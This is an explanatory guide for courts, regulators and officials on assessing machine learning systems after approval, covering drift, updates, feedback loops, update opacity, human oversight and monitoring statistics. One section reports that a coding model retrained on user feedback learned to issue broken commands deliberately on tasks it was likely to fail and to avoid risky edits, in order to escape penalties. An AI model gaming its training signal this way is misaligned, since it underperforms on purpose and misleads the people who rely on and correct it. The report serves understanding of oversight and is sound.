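# How Courts, Regulators and Officials Can Judge Machine Learning Systems Throughout Their Use

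## What changes in a learned system after it is approved?

A learned system is software whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules, together with the people and procedures around it. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks use them to stop suspicious payments, and public offices use them to decide which files an official opens first. Chatbots and coding assistants are also learned systems. In many of these fields, someone with authority examines and approves the system before it is used. The system may then stay in service for years, and its performance can come to differ greatly from what the examiners saw, sometimes though nobody has changed the software.

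A tax office that fines every return arriving after 31 January applies a rule that a programmer typed and a lawyer can read. To choose which returns to audit, it might instead use a learned system. The office would gather a hundred thousand old returns with their audit results, and a training procedure would adjust a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's scores fit those results fairly well. Nobody wrote the resulting rule or can point to the line that sends a particular return to audit. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, draws a similar boundary. It excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons" but includes some systems that reason from encoded knowledge, so the Act's category is a little wider than learned systems.

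Written rules also become outdated. A benefit cap fixed in euros is worth less every year that prices rise, but anyone who reads the rule can see the figure. A fitted model's assumptions about the world are spread through its weights, and people often discover that one of them has failed only when the system starts getting cases wrong.

### Who has to decide

An oversight body is a court, regulator, legislature, public audit office or similar institution with authority over a system it did not build. It deals with a provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its first decision is often whether to approve the system. Later, it decides whether to let the system stay in use, restrict it to certain places or tasks, or withdraw it. If the system has hurt someone, a court may have to decide on compensation. The court then needs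 to know how the system worked on the day of the harm, which may be long after the approval.

These bodies seldom monitor the systems directly. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. In the arrangement it describes, the manufacturer monitors its product and the regulator uses audits and reporting duties to check that the manufacturer is doing so. An official will therefore usually hear about a change second-hand, and needs to know what kinds of change there are.

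### The cases change

X stands for the facts the system receives about a case, and Y stands for the right answer. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of case occurs. Data drift is a change in P(X).

Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a tool that analyzes patients' speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its makers trained it on native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it across the country, it processes accents and sentence patterns that are new to it and begins to flag healthy people as impaired.

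A system's results can change even when the people it assesses do not. The same review describes an evaluation of a breast-screening system in which a software update to the X-ray equipment slightly altered the images. The share of women the system would have called back for more tests tripled, although nobody had altered the model.

A larger study shows how drift can build up unnoticed between testing and use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends recalling a woman, using images from around 2016. At one screening service, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader.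 At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

The system could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. The usual measure of that skill, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The problem was the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, human readers who had become less ready to recall women, and a different mix of cases. The machines probably mattered a good deal, since in the older images the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

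### A worked example

Suppose a screening tool catches 80% of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Its provider tested it in a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the condition. A health service then offers it to the general public, of whom 2% have it.

| Per 1,000 people screened | Clinic (10% have it) | General public (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
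| True cases flagged | 80 | 16 |
| People without it, wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |

If p is the share of people who have the condition, the share of flags that are right is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)). The model is the same and only p has changed, but a flag is now less likely to be right. A doctor who learned in the clinic that nearly half of flags are right will now trust them too much, because about six in seven are wrong.

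The provider could also truthfully state that the tool still catches 80% of cases and still wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It could even report that overall accuracy has improved. The tool gives the right answer for 890 of every 1,000 people in the clinic (80 correct flags and 810 correct all-clears) and for 898 of every 1,000 in the general public, because it is right more often about healthy people and the general public has a larger share of them. Yet the chance that a flagged person has the condition has fallen by more than two thirds. The arithmetic is the same if the 1,000 people are benefit claimants and the condition is fraud: 98 honest claimants face an inquiry for every 16 dishonest ones.

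The example is more favorable than practice in one respect, because it keeps the 80% and the 10% fixed. Patients in the general population often have milder disease than those in a specialist clinic, so a tool may detect a smaller share of them.

Rotalinti and colleagues call a change in how common the condition is "target drift" and classify it as data drift. But the chance that a person with given readings is ill changes too, so the example also involves the next kind of change, and real events rarely fit only one category.

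### The right answer changes

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the facts of the case. After the change, the same facts have a different right answer.

Payment fraud is a common example. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes fraudsters who devise new strategies against an online payment system while honest buyers adopt new ways to pay, such as mobile wallets. A pattern that used to indicate fraud may now come from an honest customer with a new phone.

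*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the freelance platform Freelancer.com. Before chatbots were widely used, a carefully tailored application predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully, and employers valued the tailoring. A markedly better-tailored application (by one standard deviation) raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26. Once chatbots let anyone produce a tailored application with a click, tailoring no longer predicted success among the people hired.

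*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied how employers on the same platform reacted when it launched its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. The link between tailoring and being contacted by an employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores. Both studies concern human employers, not hiring software. A screening model fitted to the older applications would have kept giving tailored letters higher scores until someone retrained it.

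Officials sometimes deliberately change what counts as the right answer. When medical authorities revise the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes, a patient whose blood sugar has not changed can be classed as diabetic overnight. A parliament that amends the conditions for a benefit can likewise change the correct decision on any claim that a learned system sorts. An oversight body can therefore cause concept drift itself, and this kind of drift happens at once. Rotalinti and colleagues contrast abrupt drift, over days or weeks, with gradual drift that might take five to ten years, as when a population ages.

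### The provider changes the system

An update is a deliberate change to the model, its data, its thresholds or the software around it. It can be very small. After about two weeks Kelly and colleagues moved the threshold of the mammography system, leaving every weight as it was, and the recall rate at the first service fell from 11.3% to 6.7%. (Rotalinti and colleagues class such a change as concept drift, because it alters what the model counts as positive. For an overseer it is more useful to treat it as an update: a person decided on it, on a date, and can be asked why.)

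Retraining a model with the same data, code and algorithm can produce a different model, because training involves chance (Liu and Yu, 2026, *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*). Providers of general-purpose models usually make much larger changes than this when they update them. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, warns that behaviour can drift between releases even while overall capability improves. An upgrade that makes the model better on average may therefore remove a narrow behaviour that a deployer's work depends on.

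*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours, after a round of tests. The model learned two unintended habits from this retraining. Because the training process discarded examples in which the model had issued a broken command, the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and corrected both, but its account covers only the habits it noticed.

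### Someone finds a new use for it

A hospital buys a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and uses it to send reminders. A year later, a manager starts using the predictions to give those patients the worst slots. The software and the patients are the same, but a mistake that used to result in an unnecessary text message now delays someone's treatment. An error rate that was acceptable for sending reminders may be too high for assigning slots, and nobody has tested the system for that use. General-purpose models make this kind of change easy, since a deployer can turn a drafting assistant into a tool for judging complaints by typing a new instruction.

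De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that a model depends on its organisation and its time and is "not transferable". They draw on fifteen years of applied work in government. They accept that large pre-trained models carry general patterns of language or vision from place to place, but hold that the fit with one office's definitions, resources and odd cases does not carry over. This is probably too strong as a general rule. In the historical part of the mammography study, the system performed well at all five screening services despite their different patients and working practices. A system that works in one place can therefore work in another, but somebody has to check it in each new place.

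### The system shapes its own future cases

Feedback occurs when a system's decisions affect the data it later receives. De Unánue and Sobrino describe a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases to work on first. Staff interview witnesses and analyse evidence in high-scoring cases, which may succeed because of that work, while low-scoring cases wait and weaken. If the office then trains the next version on the results, the old scores will look more accurate than they were.

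The distortion can also make a useful system look inaccurate. In another of their examples, a clinic predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care and sends outreach workers to those at highest risk. When a visit works, the patient stays in care, and the record shows a warning that did not come true. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have the same problem. Rotalinti and colleagues note that early treatment prompted by an alert can simultaneously change the patient's condition, the tests that doctors order, and the link between the warning signs and the outcome. Measured accuracy may therefore fall because the system is failing or because its warnings are helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts.

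### Frozen systems and systems that go on learning

Some learned systems keep adjusting their weights while in use. Others keep the same weights until the provider issues a new version. EU law covers both, because under the statutory definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but does not have to.

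Frozen systems are the most common kind today. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* reports that most deployed medical systems remain effectively locked, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* finds that the Chinese and Japanese device regulators tend to approve locked versions. According to *Who moved my scan?*, many American providers switch learning off at deployment to avoid needing new approval. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) finds that providers of AI assistants also "overwhelmingly" keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains the practical reason, which is that each test report and outside sign-off applies to one exact set of weights, so none of them still applies once a model changes its weights.

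However, a system can change even when its model's weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired frozen models with an external memory that turned each finished task into written rules for the next one, and success rates rose as the memory filled. Two customers with the same model but different memories have, in effect, different systems. Composer falls between fixed systems and those that keep learning, since each version is fixed but may last only an afternoon. Freezing a model also doesn't protect it against drift, which affected the mammography system even though its weights never changed.

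Medical device law in the US and EU started from the assumption that devices would change little after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised about 1,450 such devices, evaluates each "at a point in time" and expects it to stay largely unchanged. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* describes the European rules as designed for devices that are static when they receive their certificate. Legislators have begun to adapt these schemes, and the law has its own tests for when a change matters. But under any scheme, an approval is evidence about only one version of a system, in one setting, at one time. An official who relies on it later has to find out which of the three still holds.

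## Why do lawyers, regulators and officials find these systems hard to assess?

An official checking whether an old approval still holds has to compare the system in use today with the version that was examined. Four things make this hard. Often nobody can explain why a learned system gave a particular answer, or why the answer has changed. Lawyers mostly judge single decisions, while engineers judge error rates over many. The provider usually holds the data and the documents. Oversight bodies are short of staff, time and sometimes legal powers. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a training course won't help a judge if the provider refuses to open its files.

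### Why did the answer change?

An engineer can print out every weight in a model and still be unable to explain one of its answers. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes update opacity, a form of this problem that appears only when somebody changes the system. It occurs when a model gives a different output for the same input after an update, and expert humans "cannot, upon inspection, say why".

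Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's findings and accepts the system's diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same findings and history. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is better, because an update can replace right answers with wrong ones.

The compatibility score, a measure that Hatherley takes from computer science, is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version of a benefits system decides 900 of 1,000 test claims correctly, the new version decides 920 correctly, and the score is 0.95. The new version has kept 855 of the old correct answers, lost 45 and corrected 65 old errors. The provider can truthfully report an improvement, even though 45 claimants who would have got the right decision before the update would now get the wrong one. Nobody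 can tell why from the score.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes three ways the problem arises. The information may not exist, because nobody logged the change or kept the old version. It may exist but be out of reach, buried in technical files or scattered across departments. Or the reader may have it but be unable to use it, because it is too detailed, too abstract or too technical. A doctor in acute care may be entitled to read the update notes but have no realistic chance to do so.

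Announcing every change would give users too many trivial notices. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose disclosing only changes large enough to affect how far a given user should rely on the system. But if the provider decides which changes are large enough, the overseer must again trust the provider.

Human experts also change their advice without telling anyone why, but Hatherley argues that they differ from these systems in three ways: they can answer questions about the change, small changes in what they know seldom transform their answers, and each expert affects fewer cases. The first difference is weaker than it looks, because people's accounts of their own reasoning can be inaccurate too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that American federal courts claim to weigh up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes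 but appear to use two. Still, a judge who states a reason is committed to it, and an appeal court can test it against the case file.

A language model will also give reasons on request. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that these reasons need not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says that courts and agencies might believe such explanations without recognising how unreliable they are, and recommends tying those explanations to verifiable records.

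An oversight body can make some decisions without an explanation of how the system works. Whether a screening tool should stay in use depends mainly on how often it is right, and an outsider with suitable data can measure that without understanding the model's weights. But Hatherley notes that a system may be more reliable than doctors across the whole population and less reliable for one community or one disease. Opacity does most harm when someone must justify a single outcome or predict how the system will behave in untested conditions.

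### One case and a thousand cases

A tribunal usually asks whether one decision about one person was right, given the reasons the decision-maker had at the time, while an engineer asks how often a system errs. Their answers about the same system can both be correct and still appear to contradict each other.

Suppose Anna applies to her council for a hardship grant, and a learned system rejects her. Of every 1,000 applicants, 400 are entitled to the grant. The council might be using either of two systems:

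| Per 1,000 applicants | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people rejected | 20 | 240 |
| People approved who are not entitled | 30 | 160 |
| Correct decisions | 950 | 600 |
| All rejections | 590 | 680 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 97% | 65% |

If Anna is entitled and the council uses the good system, she is one of the 20 people wrongly rejected. The council can't answer her appeal by showing that 97% of rejections are right. If she earns too much to qualify and the council uses the bad system, the tribunal dismisses her appeal because the rejection is right. Nothing in her file shows that the system rejects 240 of every 400 people who are entitled.

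Appeals alone may not show which of two systems wrongly rejects more people. If ten entitled people appeal against each system, a careful tribunal will allow all twenty appeals. To judge the systems, it would need to know how many entitled people each one rejected, including those who never appealed.

Someone can at least check Anna's entitlement, but many systems predict the future. If a risk tool gives a defendant a 65% chance of reoffending and the defendant never does, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Researchers can test such predictions only across a group. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk tools measure calibration. The evidence is also always incomplete, because courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if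 released.

These tools are fairly weak predictors. A review of six American pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73, on the same measure where guessing would score 0.5 and the London mammography system scored 0.98. A judge who treats a tool's rating of a defendant as a fact about that person will often be misled. In experiments, judges have also neglected how common something is, as the doctor did in the screening example.

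Choosing the threshold for calling a defendant high risk does not require a statistician. With a low threshold, courts jail more people who would not have offended, while with a high one they release more people who will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a question of values, and a legislator is at least as well placed to answer it as an engineer.

Some courts have tried to combine the two ways of judging by requiring human discretion. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it must be good enough to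 do so. Requiring judges to use their discretion does not test whether the score meets that standard.

Lawyers' habit of treating a product as fixed causes a separate problem. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how a tool can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register even after a provider's update changes what it does. An inspector who checks that staff completed each form will find nothing missing. By the time a tribunal hears Anna's appeal, the council may have replaced the version that rejected her, and running her details through the new version would show only what that version would decide.

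### The provider holds the evidence

A bank or public office often buys its system from a firm that built it on another company's model. Reed and colleagues describe what each of the three knows. The company that trained the model knows many of its failures but not how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model is often smaller and less expert. The bank or office understands the job but may never hear of faults the other two found.

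Lawyers, regulators and officials may not receive a warning about a system's risks. A supplier may keep the warning confidential, or may not have noticed the risk. Sometimes the risk comes from combining two companies' products and appears only in use. A disclosure order helps when a supplier is withholding a warning, but not when nobody knows about the risk.

Secrecy can also make a simple system look mysterious. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, publishes little about how the tool works. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum of a few facts about the defendant. The Public Safety Assessment, a rival tool, uses nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers, so a clerk can calculate the score by hand. If COMPAS is as simple as it appears, lawyers could understand it once they had the formula. Courts have had to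 decide how much of this secrecy to accept.

A lawyer would learn almost nothing from the billions of weights in a larger model, even if they were published. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can order a provider to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether the provider has complied.

### Too little time, too few powers

Engin and colleagues also argue that governments often have formal authority over these systems but lack the technical means to use it. They think the gap is widest in poorer countries, where regulators face companies with far greater technical and legal resources. Their argument about institutions is plausible, but they do not measure how many inspectors would be enough.

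The evidence on how time pressure affects individual experts is better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment in pathology, experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI system's figure, and it influenced them more under time stress. An official with a long queue of files may face similar pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight works only if staff know they may override the system, have practised on cases where it was wrong, and can slow down to disagree without damaging their careers.

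The law can give reviewers little basis for assessing a system. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency could avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result. Many laws let a person ask for human review afterwards, but this helps only those who learn of the decision, know their rights and have the means to pursue them.

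*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests some checks that need little technical skill. An auditor can look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the files, or who never override the system. These checks can expose officials who approve recommendations without properly reviewing them, but they can't show whether an official who overrides the system is right to do so.

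### Do officials and judges notice bad advice?

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an experiment in the Netherlands, researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Neither pattern appeared in a later round with civil servants, held soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

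Green is much more pessimistic about the wider research, concluding that people, including experts, are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many erroneous risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines that case.

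Judges often ignore the advice of risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a tool in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They were wrong about who would reoffend as often as judges who did not see it. The review finds little sign of over-reliance and cites evidence from Virginia that such a tool's influence declined over time.

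The trial can't show that judges are good at spotting errors, because a judge who accepts 70% of recommendations might be picking out the sound ones or choosing at random. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also point out that a 2023 analysis of the trial covers only one judge. And most of the tools in this research are older statistical formulas, far simpler than many systems officials now have to assess.

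Some judges seem to be good at overriding algorithms. A study of 62 judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult or facing aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Whether overrides improve or worsen decisions therefore depends on the judge and what they notice.

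Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that people and algorithms can work well together. They ran a trial, with a sample of 4,681, in American child protection teams that decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that a child would be removed into foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

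The teams' notes suggest that the score alerted them to changes in a family's circumstances. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. They also had advantages that a lone official who receives an unexplained score does not have: they knew what information went into the score, had facts that the algorithm lacked, and discussed each case in a group of about five.

Results from one workplace may not hold in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that a judge's response to advice depends partly on how often the advice appears, how busy the judge is and how much the judge trusts it. A trial that provides scores in half of a judge's cases might therefore produce different results from those in a court that provides them in every case.

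### Do explanations help?

Much of the evidence on whether explanations help people assess these systems is discouraging. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and others in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its mistakes. Hatherley adds that some explanation techniques produce reassuring pictures even for an untrained model. Most such techniques describe only the current version of a model, so they can't explain why its answers differ from last year's.

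Newer results are more encouraging for explanations with a narrow purpose. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made simulated parole decisions fairer. The researchers invented both the AI recommendations and the explanations so that they could control the bias in each, and they accept that this limits what the result shows about real systems. In real use, the explanation might be wrong as well as the recommendation.

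Accuracy may matter more. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker can check a factual answer against the rules, but can seldom do the same with a prediction about a person.

### Is knowledge missing, or access?

People without technical training already supervise complicated things. Few ministers or judges could design a clinical trial or an aircraft wing, yet they make and apply the law on medicines and aviation. Doctors relied on evidence that aspirin relieves pain for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it does so. On this view, overseers of learned systems mainly lack the right to see the evidence and the authority to act on it. COMPAS supports this view, since it is a simple tool that outsiders find hard to understand only because its maker keeps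 the formula private.

The comparison with medicines and aviation has limits. Regulators in those fields employ pharmacologists, statisticians and engineers, so ministers without technical training rely on expert staff. A medicine also keeps the same formula after approval, whereas a provider may change a machine learning model several times a year.

Banks are a closer comparison, because they change their business constantly and their supervisors expect them to. British financial regulation makes named senior managers answerable for their part of a firm. But Reed and colleagues argue that this arrangement assumes managers can foresee and control the risks, which is harder when software makes and carries out decisions by itself. A 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, also warned that it might become difficult to identify who was responsible. So although bank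 supervision is supposed to show how to solve this difficulty, it faces the same difficulty itself.

The causes of update opacity suggest that each side is right about some cases. If the record of a change is in the provider's archive, the overseer needs access. If the overseer has the record but can't understand it, the overseer needs knowledge. If nobody kept a record, neither access nor knowledge will help, and the law should have required a record earlier.

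The experiments on judges and caseworkers test people who receive advice about one case at a time, so they don't settle the dispute. A regulator has weeks to decide whether a whole system is fit for use and, ideally, has figures from thousands of cases. Green himself treats these as different tasks. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to publish a justification, including evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. This might avoid the weaknesses he finds in case-by-case review, but it assumes that the people who approve the algorithm can judge the evidence.

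Researchers could test this directly by giving teams of regulatory staff the same set of systems, some with planted faults. One fault might be a threshold set using outdated images, and another might be an update that improved average performance but harmed a small group. Half the teams would receive only what providers normally publish. The other half would also get the test data, a dated record of changes and permission to run their own tests. Some teams in each half would have a technical adviser.

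The comparison with medicines and aircraft would look sound if access alone let teams find most of the faults. If teams with full access did little better until an adviser joined them, the main shortage would be knowledge. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since a team could catch every fault by flagging everything. Regulators that gained inspection powers years before or after they hired specialists could provide cheaper but weaker evidence, provided they kept a record of the faults they found and missed.

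## What can an overseer without technical training ask for, and how should the figures be read?

The right to inspect a provider's files helps only an overseer who knows what to ask for. Eight items cover most of what a court, committee or inspectorate needs, and none requires understanding the model's weights.

| Ask for | What an overseer can learn from it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The stated purpose | Whether staff now use the system for something nobody tested | A purpose so broad that any use fits it |
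| The baseline | How well the system performed at approval, on which cases and when | A single accuracy figure with no number of cases |
| The monitoring plan | What somebody measures, how often, and how long they wait for outcomes | A plan that covers only speed and outages |
| The change log | Which version decided a given case, and what had changed before then | Gaps, or entries such as "general improvements" |
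| Results by subgroup | Which people or cases suffer most of the errors | Averages only |
| Thresholds that trigger action | How bad the figures must get before anyone responds | Thresholds that somebody chose after seeing the results |
| A named person who must act | Who is answerable, and whether they have the authority to intervene | A committee or a shared mailbox |
| A way to switch the system off | Whether the organisation can still do the work without it | Nobody has ever tried |

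If a provider says its system is 95% accurate, an overseer can follow up by asking how many cases it was tested on, what year they came from, and who decided the right answers. In the London mammography study, asking how old the test images were would have pointed towards the problem, since they were about seven years old.

### The Model and System Dossier

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the law professor Nicholas Caputo, proposes that American agencies compile most of this evidence in a "Model and System Dossier". An agency would have to produce one whenever it adopted a new AI system that it would rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier has nine parts:

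- the system's scope and its role in decisions
- where its data came from
- its measured performance, including results for different groups
- attempts to make it fail
- the monitoring plan, with the thresholds that trigger a review
- what the agency can reconstruct about individual decisions
- the change log
- the officials responsible
- any limits that the vendor's contract places on access.

These parts include seven of the eight items in the table. They leave out a way to switch the system off, which is serious because an agency that has let its experienced caseworkers go may be unable to stop using a system even after learning that it is faulty.

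The dossier would also answer some questions that a layperson might not think to ask. The agency would have to state whether a human reviews every output, only the flagged ones or none, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice. If a vendor withheld something as a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why, so that a court could judge whether the secrecy was justified. The amount of detail would depend on the stakes, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more documentation than one that sorts incoming mail.

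The dossier would form part of the administrative record, the file that a court reviews when somebody challenges an agency's action. A claimant could then argue that the agency had tested the system poorly or ignored a known fault. The agency would have to revise the dossier and give notice after an important update, such as one that substantially changed the approval rate or made results worse for one group. This is only a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults such dossiers would expose.

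### How monitoring works

Monitoring starts before a system enters use, when somebody records what normal operation looks like: the mix of cases, the spread of the system's answers and the error rate in each group. Staff can then compare later figures with this baseline.

They can compare inputs almost immediately. Many financial firms use the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of cases has shifted. For each category, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results for all categories. If people over 60 made 20% of benefit claims at the baseline and make 40% now, the index is 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) − 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.196.

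By convention, an index above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. The share of older claimants could therefore double without the index crossing that threshold. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates. An overseer can reasonably ask why a provider chose 0.2 and which shifts it would miss.

Staff can compare outputs just as quickly, for example by counting how many applicants the system rejects each week. Staff could see the London mammography system's high recall rate this way long before anyone could know which women had cancer. But a change in outputs may be correct. If a factory closes and more people become entitled to a hardship grant, the approval rate ought to rise.

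The strongest comparison is between the system's decisions and outcome data, the records of what turned out to be true, because only this directly measures whether the system was right. It is usually also the last comparison to become available. Cardholders may take days or weeks to report a fraud, and an insurance claim or a patient's illness may take years to resolve. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. Sometimes it never ends. For example, a bank can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

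An organisation can shorten the blind period by paying experts to recheck a random sample of recent decisions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) recommends including cases the system did not flag. Experts who recheck only flagged cases will never find a cancer or fraud the system missed.

Even a small sample is informative. If a system gets 5% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 100 decisions has a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. If reviewers find no errors in such a sample, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%.

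### What can anyone know before the outcomes arrive?

During the blind period, changes in inputs and outputs serve as substitute measures for accuracy. Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested some of these measures on a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, introducing artificial changes and simulating blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined measures always detected the change when the mix of transactions had shifted, but missed concept drift when the mix stayed the same.

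Better proxies of this kind would not solve the problem. If the same mix of cases reaches the same model, it will produce the same mix of answers, so neither comparison will show a difference. Fraudsters who learn to imitate honest customers exploit this. The perfect detection rate for shifted inputs is less certain to hold elsewhere, because it comes from simulated changes in one dataset and real drift may be smaller or slower.

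Some products estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives each of 1,000 decisions a 95% chance of being right, the product estimates that 50 are wrong. This works while the model's confidence is well calibrated. After concept drift, the model might still report 95% confidence when only 85% of its decisions are right, and the product would still estimate 50 errors when there were 150. Solozobov warns that these estimates typically overstate performance when overseers most need an accurate figure.

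Proxies can also cause needless alarm, since many changes in the mix of cases do no harm. They are therefore useful for deciding when to look more closely at a system, but a poor basis for declaring it safe or unsafe.

Solozobov also scores the quality of the available evidence from 0 to 1, based on its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. At day 60 of the simulation, the score was 0.242 under concept drift and 0.418 with no drift, both below Solozobov's minimum of 0.5. These values depend on weights that Solozobov chose for fraud detection, so they are not a standard for other fields. But anyone reading a monitoring report can ask about completeness and freshness, by asking what share of the decisions have a confirmed outcome and how old the latest confirmed outcome is.

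### Reading an error rate

The better of the two hardship-grant systems described earlier got 5% of its decisions wrong. Suppose the council rechecks a random sample of decisions every month and finds this month that 7% are wrong. Whether the difference needs an explanation depends on the size of the sample.

The standard error is the typical gap between the rate in a random sample and the true rate. For a true rate p and a sample of n decisions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

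| | 200 decisions rechecked | 2,000 decisions rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected at 5% | 10 | 100 |
| Errors found at 7% | 14 | 140 |
| Standard error | 1.5 percentage points | 0.49 percentage points |
| Size of the rise, in standard errors | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| How often chance alone would produce this many errors or more | About 1 month in 8 | Less than 1 month in 10,000 |

Analysts often treat a gap of more than two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 decisions, the rise is four extra errors, and the council should keep watching. With 2,000, it should ask the provider for an explanation. The calculation can't identify the cause, which might be a fault in the system, a change in the applicants or a stricter group of reviewers.

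A result that could be due to chance doesn't show that the system is working well. If the council rechecks 200 decisions a month and the rate stays at 7% for six months, the combined 1,200 decisions will show a rise of 3.2 standard errors. An official who dismissed each month's figure separately would miss the rise.

The calculation also treats the 5% baseline as exact. If that figure came from a test of 2,000 decisions, chance affected it too, and the rise in the larger sample is about 2.7 standard errors rather than 4.1. An overseer should therefore ask for the number of cases behind the baseline as well as the later figure.

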